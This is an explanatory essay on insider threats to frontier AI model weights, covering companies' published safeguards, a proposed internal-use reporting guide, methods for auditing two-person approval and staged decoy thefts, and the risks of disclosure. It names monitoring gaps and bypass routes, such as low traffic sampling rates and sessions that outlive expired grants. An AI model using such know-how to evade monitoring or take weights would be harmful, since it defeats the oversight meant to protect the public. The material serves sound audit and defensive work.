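Since SB 53 holds developers to their own frameworks, a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. An auditor can test "a second employee approves every request to read the weights". Nobody can do much with "we limit access as appropriate". The three best-documented companies differ a good deal in how much they commit to paper:

| Company | What it has published about insiders | What outsiders still can't tell |
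|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two-party approval for weights, expiring access, and a definition of the insiders its ASL-3 standard excludes | How many people have access, and how many exceptions remain |
| OpenAI | A 2024 design with multi-party approval and expiring access, and a principle that safeguards must withstand malicious insiders | Whether the design still applies to every copy of the weights |
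| Google DeepMind | Recommended RAND security levels, and measures for internal models that might undermine human control | Which level it has reached, and who approves access to its weights |

Anthropic publishes the most detail, and its critics have used that detail against it. Habryka could accuse it of breaking its policy only because the policy named the attackers its security should withstand. A company that published less would have faced fewer questions about the same controls. In May 2025, Anthropic used a footnote to exclude more insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 must protect against. SB 53 now requires a company that makes a material change like this to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, which at least makes it harder to weaken a commitment without anyone noticing.

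Independent reviews give a rather poor picture of the industry. Delaney and colleagues say their recommendations on insider threats go beyond current practice to fill safety gaps. Attack Surface AI criticised OpenAI for specifying so little about safeguards for Critical models during development. METR's work with Anthropic has been more thorough, but it examined monitoring of AI agents and the company's argument about misaligned models. None of these reviewers tested whether an engineer could get around two-party approval.

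### The April proposal for internal-use reports

Delaney and colleagues published their guide on 27 April 2026 because laws require reports but barely specify their contents. They want a developer to argue, with evidence, that using a model internally adds little risk beyond that of publicly available models. For insider threats, the argument covers whether the model would give a malicious employee much extra help, whether anyone is likely to want to misuse it, and whether the controls would stop or catch someone who tried.

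The first part gets weaker as models improve. The authors think arguments about controls are strongest when testers regularly try to defeat them. Their counts of people with each kind of access would include contractors and anyone who can reach the weights of retired but still highly capable models. A separate figure would cover versions with weaker safeguards. Reports should also describe multi-party authorisation, logging, rule violations, and tests in which an insider has help from a foreign intelligence service.

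Counting the people whose access had weaker safeguards could have exposed Anthropic's classifier gap. About 50,000 contractors could use a model with its biological classifiers off, and someone would have had to find that number if a template for Anthropic's February report had required it.

Another of the guide's measures, the number of employees flagged, could mislead a regulator. Delaney and colleagues treat a low number as evidence of safety when vetting and deterrence are also strong, but a company that monitors its staff badly will also flag few of them. Google's monitoring apparently didn't flag Ding until December 2023, by which time he had uploaded more than 500 files. To interpret the number, a regulator also needs a measured detection rate, such as the share of planted thefts that the monitoring catches.

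The guide would have developers update their reports within 14 days if a new model or a serious incident undermined the previous argument. Otherwise they would report quarterly, so that many small changes couldn't add up unnoticed. Each report should include the best counterarguments to its conclusion and explain any missing evidence. For example, a developer that left out the number of people with access to model weights would have to say why.

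Most information about misbehaving models could go into a public summary. Delaney and colleagues would put information about insider threats in a separate, confidential annex for regulators, because details of access criteria, monitoring and vetting could help a malicious employee. They compare the annex to the report from a penetration test, in which a company hires people to break into its systems. Companies rarely publish these reports. They also warn that reports to regulators are useful only to the extent that the regulator can assess them.

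### How to audit a two-person rule

An auditor should begin with the storage system that holds the weights and get from it a list of every account that can read them. The auditor can then compare that list with the current access grants. The approval system alone isn't enough, because it lists only the people who asked for access and misses anyone who never had to ask. If 240 accounts can read the weights and 60 have a current grant, the access of the other 180 has to be explained.

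Some of the 180 will be programs that serve customers or make backups. For each program, the auditor should find out who can change its code or log in as it, because those people have access too. The auditor should also identify anyone who can reset an approver's password, edit the list of approvers or add an exemption. This search could be the most valuable part of the audit, since one account that bypasses the rule can matter more than thousands of approvals that follow it.

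Next, the auditor samples uses of the weights from the storage logs, preferably from a copy of the logs held by the cloud provider, and traces each use back to an approval. Starting from the approvals would miss every use that had none. For each use, the auditor checks that the crash report or test plan existed beforehand, that the approver was someone other than the engineer and had the right knowledge, and that the engineer did only what the approval allowed.

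The hypothetical company with 30 requests a day handles 7,500 a year. If a random sample of 300 contains no faults, the auditor can be 95% confident that roughly 1% or fewer of the approvals are faulty. But the sample had only a 4% chance of including any particular request, so random sampling is much better at finding sloppy habits than at catching a thief. The auditor should also check requests made at night, repeated renewals, unusually broad grants, and pairs of colleagues who keep approving each other.

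Approvers who refuse nothing may be careless, or their colleagues may ask only for what they need. To tell the difference, an expert from outside the team can review the 300 sampled requests without seeing the decisions. If the expert would have refused or narrowed 15 of them, then about 375 requests a year should be refused or narrowed. If the approvers refused only ten and narrowed none, that would suggest they miss nearly all of the requests they should catch.

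Approval times are easier to collect than results from planted bad requests. Nobody can read a crash report in four seconds, so a large share of four-second approvals shows that people aren't reading. Long times are weaker evidence that they are, because an approver may leave a request open without reading it. Some staff will also wait before clicking once they know that an auditor measures these times. Planted bad requests are harder to game, provided the auditor writes them and the approvers' managers don't know when they will arrive.

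A staged theft tests the whole system. The board committee authorises an employee in writing to try to steal a decoy, a file of random numbers that is the same size as the weights and has the same protection. The security team shouldn't know, but one senior person must, so that they can stop anyone from calling the police or firing the tester. In later rounds, the approver can be an accomplice, or the tester can start from a contractor's account or claim to have an order from the chief executive.

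The auditor should record how long the company takes to notice and stop the transfer. At 100 megabits per second, a team that cuts the connection after ten hours has lost less than a quarter of a two-terabyte file, while one that takes two days has lost all of it, even if it reports detecting the theft.

Testing the controls on dangerous answers needs a different exercise, because the tester may steal the answers just by reading them. Someone with temporary access to a helpful-only model could hide questions about a harmless project, such as growing an ordinary laboratory yeast, among the approved ones. The auditor then checks whether the reviewers notice the pattern before the access comes up for renewal. As with the decoy, the tester obtains nothing dangerous if the reviewers miss it.

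Finally, the auditor checks that access ends when it should. One test is to give an account access for an hour, leave a session open, start a long copying job and see what still works in the second hour, because some systems refuse new logins after a grant expires but let existing sessions continue. The auditor should also compare the personnel department's list of people who left or changed teams, and each vendor's list of departed contractors, with records of when each person's last password or key stopped working.

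The longest delay in revoking access matters most. Suppose 399 people lose access within an hour of leaving, but one contractor's key works for another 150 days. The average delay is only about ten hours, which sounds tolerable even though the contractor had access for five months after leaving.

### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Companies can reasonably object to publishing all this, because a foreign intelligence service could use a list of accounts that bypass the two-person rule to decide whom to recruit. Even a single number can help an insider. Anthropic disclosed that it sampled only about 0.02% of some internal traffic, from which any dishonest employee could infer that a few dozen questions would probably escape notice.

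But the same disclosure let outsiders see how limited the monitoring was. Secrecy also protects least against the most dangerous insiders, such as an engineer who maintains the approval system and already knows its exceptions. A company that keeps everything confidential may therefore hide its weaknesses mainly from the board, the public and regulators, who could make it fix them.

Cleared reviewers, whom the government has vetted and who are legally bound to secrecy, could see the details, including the account list, the alarm settings and the results of the staged thefts. The public could see the scope of the audit, the number of people with each kind of access, the number of serious faults, and the date by which the company fixed them. The NSA's inspector general publicly reported that two-person controls were still deficient without identifying the specific weaknesses an intruder could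 exploit.

Publishing numbers with a delay would reduce the danger further. An attacker gains little from learning that a company had 180 unexplained accounts last spring if it has since closed them. SB 53 already supports a version of this by letting developers redact published documents for security reasons, provided they describe and justify each redaction as far as security allows and keep the original for five years. An investigator could later check whether a redaction protected the model weights or just the company's reputation.

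Cleared reviewers need to be independent as well as discreet. The obvious federal candidate is CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently had CAISSI officials report informally to one of its offices, which raised concerns about their independence. California's emergency office is more independent of the White House, but SB 53 gives it only summaries, not systems to test. Whoever does the reviews will also hold detailed records of several AI companies' weaknesses, and will need a two-person rule for access to them.
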